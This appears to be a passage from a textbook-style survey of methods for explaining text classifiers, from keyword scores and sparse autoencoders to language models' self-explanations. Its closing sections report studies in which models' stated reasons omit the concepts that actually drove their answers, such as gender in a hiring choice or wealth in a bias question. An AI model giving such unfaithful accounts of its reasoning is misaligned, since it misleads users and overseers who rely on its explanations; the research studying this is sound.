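| Rule | "refund" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the reviews that contain the word | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sum over all reviews | 1.0 | 40 |
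| Square root of the sum of absolute scores | 1.0 | 6.3 |

A word's mean score measures how strongly it counts in the texts where it appears. Ranking by the mean tends to fill the top of the list with rare words whose scores are based on only a few texts. The sum measures how much a word contributes across the whole collection. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used the square root of the summed absolute scores to pick a set of representative texts. Taking the square root doesn't change how the words rank, but ignoring whether scores are positive or negative does.

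Whether a keyword list averages signed or absolute scores matters when a word has several senses. "Cold" counts against a hotel in "the receptionist was cold" and in its favour in "cold beer by the pool". If "cold" scores 0.3 in ten reviews and −0.3 in ten others, its mean signed score is zero and it drops off the list. With absolute scores it ranks high, but the list no longer shows which label it supports.

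The opposite problem is that one idea can be spread over several entries. Suppose that "rude" appears in 60 reviews, "impolite" in 25 and "surly" in 15, each time with a score of 0.4. Their summed scores are 24, 10 and 6. "Dirty", with the same score in 70 reviews, gets 28 and tops the list, although the three words for rudeness total 40. This happens even if no review contains two of the synonyms, so it is a separate problem from synonyms sharing credit within one text.

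### Anchors: rules made of words

A keyword list also cannot express that "not" and "helpful" count against a hotel only in combination. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues published a method called Anchors, which produces short rules instead of scores. An anchor is a set of words $A$ from the text $x$ that is nearly sufficient for the label. The method keeps these words, randomly changes the others, and counts how often the classifier $f$ gives the original label. With $z$ for an altered copy of the text,

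$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\bigr], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr\bigl[z \text{ contains } A\bigr]$$

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 0.95. The search adds words to candidate rules until some reach that precision, then selects the one with the highest coverage.

For the hotel review, the rule "not" might have a precision of 0.80 and the rule "not, helpful" a precision of 0.97. Adding a word usually raises precision and always narrows the set of texts to which the rule applies. Coverage measured on altered copies of the review is a poor guide to how many real texts the rule covers. If each word is kept with a probability of one half, every two-word rule covers a quarter of the copies. Counting the real reviews that contain both words is more informative, and might give a coverage of 2%.

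Unlike a highlight, an anchor comes with a precision, which measures how reliably its words produce the label. But that precision holds only for altered texts like those used to measure it. "The staff were not only helpful but charming" contains both words of the rule, "not" and "helpful", and random replacement rarely produces such a sentence. The rule also does not apply to a review that uses "unhelpful" instead.

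### A direction learned from examples

Concept methods get around the choice of words by using the classifier's internal activity. Consider four ways of making the hotel guest's complaint:

- "The staff were not helpful."
- "Nobody at the desk could be bothered."
- "We waited an hour to check in."
- "Reception ignored our calls."

They share no content words, so a keyword list would need an entry for each. But a classifier that treats them alike may have similar internal representations of them.

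TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", tests for a concept that the user has chosen in advance. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and demonstrated it on image classifiers. For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Collect texts that express the concept, such as complaints about service, and texts that do not.
2. Run all of them through the classifier and record the internal activity $\phi(x)$ at one layer.
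3. Train a linear model to separate the two groups. The direction $v_C$ points across the boundary towards the texts with the concept.
4. Measure how quickly the output for a label would change if the activity moved a little in that direction.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark for concept explanations, write the last step for class $k$ as

$$\text{TCAV}_k(C; x) = \nabla \mathcal{N}_k\bigl(\phi(x)\bigr) \cdot v_C$$

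where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the classifier's output for that class. With only two coordinates, a gradient of (0.5, 0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, so more of the concept would raise the output. The original TCAV score for a class is the share of its texts for which this number is positive.

The direction $v_C$ depends on the examples. If every text in the concept group also complains about the food, $v_C$ may stand for complaints in general, and readers could not tell this from the score. Like token gradients, the score can also be near zero for a concept that matters a lot.

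### Features found without examples

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a small network that receives the internal activity $\mathbf{h}$ for a token and has to reproduce it from a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, most of which must be zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

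Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close to $\mathbf{h}$ as possible. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction, which plays the same role as $v_C$ in TCAV. In one example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), a BERT classifier represents each token by 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, but only eight can be active for any one token.

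The features have no names at first. To name one, someone collects the texts in which it is most active, and a person or a language model other than the classifier describes what those texts have in common. If the four complaints above were a feature's strongest examples, its name might be "complains about service".

### When a concept misses a wording

A feature named after its strongest examples may not respond to every text that fits the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave 15 texts that activated it to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten similar new ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

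Of 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If every feature had an 80% chance of responding to each text, about 44 of the 1,347 would respond to half or fewer, but almost none would respond to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not cause the failures. People who compared 62 of the failed texts with the original examples rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples.

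These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues drew. They dropped features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when their example texts were shortened. The test is also easier than real rewording would be. In their illustration, a feature responds to "watermelon" and the new texts all contain that word. A feature that detects a single word could therefore have perfect sensitivity and still miss every synonym.

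One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for mathematics may not respond to a text about algebra if the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra. Similarly, the summary of a review about a long wait at the desk could omit "complains about service", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier had not detected a service complaint.

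### Autoencoders for classifiers

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on large collections of general text, so most features have nothing to do with any particular label. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted the method to language models that classify sentences. Their system, ClassifSAE, has four main changes:

- It uses one internal state for the whole sentence, taken from BERT's classification token or, in a decoder, from the last token before the label.
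- It trains on the texts of the classification task, of which it needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000.
- A small additional classifier, trained at the same time, has to reproduce the language model's labels from a reserved group of features. This pushes information about the label into that group, which then serves as the explanation.
- A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than a tenth of the sentences in a training batch.

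The experiments covered seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method was set to find 20 concepts. The baselines were an ordinary sparse autoencoder; independent component analysis (ICA), a classical statistical technique; ConceptSHAP, which searches for a set of concepts sufficient to recover the predictions; and HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to have a large effect on the output.

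To measure influence, Le Bail and colleagues set a concept's activity to zero and counted how often the label changed, using only the sentences in which the concept had been active. To measure interpretability, they converted these sentences into embeddings with a separate model and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They rescaled the result so that zero means no more alike than random pairs. These are the averages over the four datasets for the smallest and the largest model:

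| Method | BERT: labels changed | BERT: similarity | Llama: labels changed | Llama: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

HI-Concept had the most influential concepts for six of the seven models, all except Llama. ClassifSAE had the highest similarity for the same six. The paper claims that ClassifSAE had the highest similarity for every model and task, but ConceptSHAP's average is slightly higher on Llama.

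Concepts that are active in few sentences tend to score higher on the similarity measure. An ICA component is active in every sentence, so its similarity has to be near zero. For BERT, ClassifSAE's concepts were active in about 10% of sentences and HI-Concept's in 39%, a difference at least partly due to the penalty on frequent activity. The measure also compares whole sentences, so a concept that groups complaints about service in hotels, banks and airlines would probably score lower than one that groups sentences about hotels. It also doesn't penalise a concept for missing half of the relevant sentences. Le Bail and colleagues left out such a penalty because it would require labels for every concept.

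Finding the relevant features is harder when there are 6,144 of them instead of 20, so Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool for it called SAEfarer. For each feature, the tool tabulates predicted labels against true ones for the texts in which at least one token activates the feature. A user can then rank the features by any cell of this table. Choosing "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one brings up the features that most often accompany this mistake. Highlights explain one error at a time, but this ranking can show that many errors share a theme.

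Ranking by percentage favours rare features, since a feature active in only four articles reaches 50% with two errors. The tool therefore displays how often each feature is active. More fundamentally, the rankings measure only correlation. For example, the classifier nearly always labels articles "Sports" when they activate a feature that responds to sports statistics, but it might give them the same label without that feature.

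In a pilot study, five doctoral students who work on interpretability each explored a news classifier with the tool for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful, but complained that the tool displayed only a few tokens around each activation, so they could not always tell what a feature meant or whether an apparent error was really a wrong label in the data. When a user copied one of these snippets into the tool's test box, the feature sometimes responded differently, because its activity depends on the rest of the article. Some participants doubted the quality of the features. Most wanted to see all the features active in a given text, which a concept summary of a single decision would need.

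### The number of features sets the level of detail

The user decides how many features an autoencoder has, which affects how broad the concepts are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a feature from earlier work that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In an autoencoder with more features, it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. A "complains about service" feature could likewise split into "rude staff", "slow check-in" and "unanswered calls".

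Splitting a concept can change which concepts seem to matter. If influence is averaged over all texts, each of the three narrower concepts gets only part of the original's influence, and "dirty room" may overtake them just as "dirty" overtook "rude" in the keyword list. Measuring influence only in the texts where a concept is active, as Le Bail and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

A larger dictionary can contain new concepts as well as finer versions of those in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of eight sizes on GPT-2 and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They used the similarity between feature directions to predict which features would improve it. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary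 half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". A summary may therefore omit a concept that the model represents because the dictionary has no feature for it.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. Since training rewards having few active features, a large dictionary may learn "blue square" and have no feature for "blue". Similarly, a hotel dictionary might learn "rude receptionist at a luxury hotel".

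To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdowns are partial, since the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is correct and recommend trying several for the task at hand. The number of concepts in a summary of a classifier therefore depends on the size the user chooses and doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

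### Changing the concept in the text

You can test a concept summary by editing the text. If "complains about service" is strong evidence for the label, the classifier should give a very different output when the review describes good service instead and everything else stays the same.

Abraham and colleagues collected such versions. They started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned. In a toy example, "rude waiter" becomes "friendly waiter" while the praise for the lobster stays. Including the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. Five people checked the aspects in each text and five rated it from one to five stars. The effect of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions:

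$$\text{effect} = \mathcal{N}(x^{C=c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x^{C=c})$$

Averaged over many reviews, these effects say something about the classifier that no highlight can. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Ratings by people | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

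Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service affected BERT about 45% more strongly than it affected the people.

They then compared the measured effects with those estimated by six explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP. As a baseline, they found another review with the same aspects as the edited version, such as good food and good service, and used the classifier's output for that review in place of its output for the edited version. For BERT, this baseline did best overall. Only one method, which removes a concept from the model's internal activity by repeated linear projection, tied with it on the direction of the effects.

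The comparison favours the baseline in one respect, because the baseline receives the intended change as input. TCAV and ConceptSHAP give the same score whether the service becomes good or the review stops mentioning it. This makes their poor results less surprising, but it also means a reader can't use their scores to find out how a particular change would affect the prediction, which is what a reader is most likely to ask.

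Human edits are expensive, and an editor may change more than the intended aspect. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write all the texts from specified concepts. They built datasets about diseases, job applications and workplace violence. For each, a causal model defines how the concepts influence one another, and the language model writes a text from the concepts' values, a template and an invented author. To change a concept, the researchers assign it a new value, update the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same template and author.

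If a change in an applicant's education also changes their work experience, the measured effect includes the effects of both, whereas the editors of the restaurant data tried to hold all other aspects constant. A method that correctly isolates the effect of education could therefore score badly on the applicant data.

Toker and colleagues also measure whether a method ranks concepts correctly, since many methods give scores on arbitrary scales. For two changes $c_1$ and $c_2$, they check for each class whether

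$$\text{sign}\bigl[\text{effect}(c_1) - \text{effect}(c_2)\bigr] = \text{sign}\bigl[M(c_1) - M(c_2)\bigr]$$

where $M$ is the method's score. If improving the service changes the output by 0.30 and reducing the noise changes it by 0.05, scores of 8 and 3 pass the test. Across five classifiers, the best methods resembled the earlier baseline. They matched each text with similar ones, using the internal activity of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, and still left considerable room for improvement. GPT-4o and some other language models reacted very little when demographic concepts changed, perhaps because their developers had trained them not to.

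### Does SHAP rank concepts correctly?

SHAP can score the features found by an autoencoder in the same way it scores words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such scores with the effects of changing the features directly. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the 32,768 features of an autoencoder for GPT-2, and applied SHAP to both. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful".

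The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects across 116 features. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41* |

SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features mattered but none of the direction of their effects, while the plain weights indicated direction but not importance. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more than any of them correlated with the interventions, so agreement among attribution methods did not help in judging them.

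The failure on direction may say more about the averaging than about SHAP. For a linear classifier, Xie and Al-Moubayed's average score for feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its average activity in 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely a matter of chance. A feature that favours "positive" gets a negative score whenever the reference sentences happen to contain a little more of it. The weights lack this random factor, which would explain their better result.

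Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among active features, these scores correlated positively but weakly with the direction of the effects (0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network). Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because SHAP explained the small classifiers while the interventions tested GPT-2, and even a perfect explanation of one might not fit the other.

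Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features that changed when they added a sentiment clause, but only 0.52 when they deleted the sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly instead of a few strongly. So a concept summary based on such scores is better at listing what a review contains than at showing that something missing, such as praise for the staff, affected the label.

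### Different training runs, different features

The concepts also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activity with identical settings. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none.

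The unstable features, those found in at most 5% of runs, tended to respond to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. Automatic descriptions of them used the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity.

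A simple precaution, then, is to train several autoencoders and build concept summaries from the features that recur. However, Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by how well GPT-2 predicts the next token in general text. A rare spelling pattern could still decide a label if the classifier has learned a shortcut, such as a fixed phrase that appears in every spam message. Discarding unstable features might remove the evidence of that shortcut. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the model's internal space, so they seem to divide up the same information in different ways and are not pure noise.

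### How reliable are the scores for names?

A feature's name needs checking too. The usual test gives the description to a language model, which has to predict where the feature is active in other texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether the resulting scores are reliable. They used four versions of the test on autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

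- **Simulation:** predict how active the feature is at each token.
- **Detection:** decide which passages activate it.
- **Fuzzing:** decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.
- **Purity:** check whether the feature's strongest activations are limited to the described concept.

They repeated each test after changing one part of the procedure and computed the reliability of the scores:

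$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

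| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Model that wrote it | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |

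Rewording a description made little difference to the simulation and detection scores, but it changed the fuzzing scores so much that van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. The choice of texts mattered far more than the wording. With simulation, detection or purity, the ten best-scoring features from one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance.

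Reliability between collections can be low for a legitimate reason, since a feature may have a clear meaning in ordinary prose and none in computer code. That does not explain the differences between two collections of general web text, or between two random draws from the same collection. The average score over all features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages hides the problem. Comparing descriptions would not reveal it either, because by two automatic measures they remained similar when their scores changed. Someone who keeps only the best-named concepts for a summary should therefore score each name on several independent draws of texts, because selection from a single draw depends partly on luck.

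## Can a language model name the words it relied on when it classified a text?

A user who asks a generative language model to label a text can also ask which words it relied on. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation. It requires no attribution method and no access to the model's internal activity. But the model generates it like any other text, one likely token at a time, so the words it lists may be those that people usually find important in such a text, whether or not those words affected the label.

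### The request sets the level of detail

With attribution scores, a user can shorten or lengthen a highlight after computing it. With a self-explanation, the wording of the request fixes the granularity in advance. For the hotel review, a model might give these answers:

| Request | Possible answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| List the important words | "not", "helpful", "hour", "waited" | How many words to list, and which occurrence of a repeated word counts |
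| Quote the decisive passage | "The staff were not helpful" | Which words in the passage matter |
| Make the review positive with few changes | "The staff were helpful, and we checked in at once" | Which of the changes was necessary |
| Give the reason | "The guest complains about the service" | Which words express the complaint |

A model may name different words each time it is asked. Its answer also changes when the prompt states how many words to list. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) either let five models choose the number themselves or asked for as many words as people had marked in the same text. On all three datasets, every model's list matched the human highlights more closely when the prompt gave the number.

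If a model gives its reasons before the label, they can change the decision that the user wanted to understand, because the model chooses each token based on everything before it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that asking for observations about a text made classification more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than 10 percentage points at recognising a person's ideas in prose written by an AI. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which asking for an explanation made predictions worse.

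If the label comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it, but the model may just justify whatever label is already in its context. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, collected explanations to use as examples in later prompts. When a model had misclassified a text, they had the same model explain the correct label instead. A model that can justify a label it did not choose can presumably also justify one it did choose without any record of how it chose it.

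### Removing the words on the list

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a test that needs only the model's written answers. For a film review it works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or unknown, and mention that the text may contain redacted words.
2. Ask for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
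3. Replace these words in the review with [REDACTED].
4. Start a new session, in which the model has no record of the earlier exchange, and repeat the first prompt with the redacted review.

The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review without the listed words. This test resembles comprehensiveness, but its result is a yes or no rather than a fall in probability. It is strict. If the model lists "not" and "helpful" for the hotel review, the remaining text still mentions the hour's wait, and the model may still answer "negative". The list then fails, even though both words contributed to the label.

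Madsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation in similar ways. In one, the model itself redacts the text. In the other, it edits the text to change the label, and the edit counts as faithful if the model gives the requested label in a new session. They used Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another.

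| Explanation | Mostly faithful | Mostly unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Mistral on film reviews | Llama 2 70B on film reviews and MCTest; the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Falcon |
| Text redacted by the model | Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest | Llama 2 70B on film reviews and MCTest |
| Edited text | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on all tasks |

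For film reviews alone, the best kind of explanation was different for each family of models, so a user could not have known in advance which kind to request.

The test assumes that the model can interpret redacted text and will answer "unknown" when the evidence is missing. Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt hardly changed accuracy on complete texts. They also note that word lists and self-redacted texts gave similar results, which suggests that the inserted markers did not interfere with classification. Neither check shows how a model responds to gaps in general. A model would fail with any list if it always guessed from the remaining words, and would pass with any list if it answered "unknown" whenever a text had several gaps. Redacting the same number of random words would reveal either behavior.

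A model could also pass the test without being precise, by redacting the entire text. Madsen and colleagues did not observe this, but their edited texts show a related problem. They asked Llama 2 70B to make a negative review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly the whole review and called the film "thrilling". In a new session, the model labelled the result positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, though it doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

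Madsen and colleagues asked which words determine the sentiment of the review, which may not have elicited an account of the model's own decision. In other versions of the prompt, they asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the review, but this made little difference to faithfulness for Llama 2 70B. The model may have been drawing on general knowledge of reviews in every version.

### Prompted highlights and attribution scores

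Fayyaz and colleagues prompted models to list the words they relied on, and compared these lists with attribution scores for the same models. Their datasets were e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), FEVER (whether a document supports a claim) and MedicalBios (which medical occupation a biography describes). They masked either the listed words or the same number of words with the highest attribution scores, and counted how often the label changed.

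At first the test hardly worked on e-SNLI. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B gave nearly every text the same label, and masking every word never changed the label, so no highlight could look faithful. Madsen and colleagues had discarded misclassified texts, but this does not solve the problem, because a model that always answers "entailment" still classifies the entailment texts correctly.

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on each classification task. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed afterwards, for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in that order:

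| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16 / 33 / 22 | 7 / 8 / 11 | 9 / 14 / 16 |
| Highest gradient times input | 41 / 46 / 46 | 12 / 11 / 14 | 17 / 17 / 19 |
| Marked by people | 50 / 50 / 51 | 19 / 14 / 18 | 14 / 20 / 22 |
| Random | 27 / 27 / 28 | 5 / 7 / 9 | 3 / 5 / 1 |

Gradient times input and human annotators both picked out more influential words than the models' own lists did in all nine comparisons. On e-SNLI, two of the models did worse than random selection at naming the words that affected their labels. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. On MedicalBios, the differences for the two Llama models were under three percentage points, or about three texts.

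Fine-tuning may also have disadvantaged the prompted lists, because it trained the models to give labels, not explain them. On e-SNLI, the agreement between Llama 3's lists and the human highlights fell from an F1 score of 43 to 30 after fine-tuning, while the score for gradient times input rose from 45 to 49.

MedicalBios was the only dataset on which all three models classified well without fine-tuning, with accuracies of 83 to 90%. On that dataset, masking the words that the untuned Llama 3 listed changed 37% of its labels, compared with 29% for words chosen by gradient times input and 5% for random words. For the untuned Mistral and Llama 2, gradient times input was clearly better. The study therefore supports attribution scores for fine-tuned classifiers, but the evidence is mixed for models prompted without fine-tuning.

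When all the models were told how many words to list, GPT-4 Turbo's lists agreed with people more closely than the other models' lists did. This is evidence only that its lists are plausible, because the masking results cover just the three open models.

### Stating a rule

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) used artificial tasks in which a simple rule determines the label, so the correct explanation is known, as in the test with planted words. One rule is that a text contains the word "lizard". Each text is a string of five words or numbers, and the model answers "True" or "False" after being given labelled examples. To check that a model followed the rule, they also used altered texts, such as ones with a word misspelt or in capitals. They then gave the model labelled examples again and asked it to state the rule.

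Each model had to state the three rules that it had applied most accurately. GPT-3 stated the rule correctly in 7% of cases and GPT-4 in 72%. When choosing between two statements, GPT-4 was always right, while GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified at least 90% of both ordinary and altered texts correctly for ten rules. In 200 attempts, it could not state any of these rules in its own words. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten and more than 15% on only one. A classifier can therefore follow a rule without being able to state it, even when the rule fits in a short sentence.

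GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were in the prompt when it stated the rule. It could have inferred the rule from them, as an outside observer would, without any access to its earlier decisions. Sherburn and colleagues treat stating the rule as necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. GPT-3's failure is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and the researchers had completed most of the work by June 2023.

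### Comparing stated reasons with the effects of concepts

A model asked for its reasons usually cites concepts, such as a candidate's experience or a patient's symptoms. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that affect its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

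For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was different or missing. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$:

$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the set of alternative values, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value $c$ replaced by $c'$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers also recorded how often the explanations implied that the concept had mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two quantities over its concepts.

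One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man checks the oven. The first number in each cell is the effect of the concept and the second is how often the explanations cited it:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
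| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never their wealth, which affected it a great deal. It usually answered that nobody could tell, explaining that the question was ambiguous. Yet when the question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations conceal this.

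The scores can be misleading. GPT-3.5 scores high even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, its second most influential concept. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so there is almost no variation for the mentions to correlate with. Its score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) must depend heavily on other questions, because the statistical model pools information across the dataset.

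The overall scores, with 90% intervals, come from 30 questions of each type:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the three models. Individual cases are more informative. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who checked only the stated reasons would have missed the concept that most affected the answer.

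### Evidence from newer models

Papers published in 2026 differ on how much self-explanations reveal. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no separate information about that process. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. For example, if the model cites poor service to explain its label for the hotel review, that should make it easier to predict its label for a review in which the service is good. In a structured classification task, self-explanations improved such predictions and contained information that the predictor could not have obtained from the model's inputs and outputs alone. This is evidence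 that not every self-explanation is just a guess about what people would find convincing. But some explanations misled the predictor, so a particular explanation may be unreliable even though explanations helped on average.

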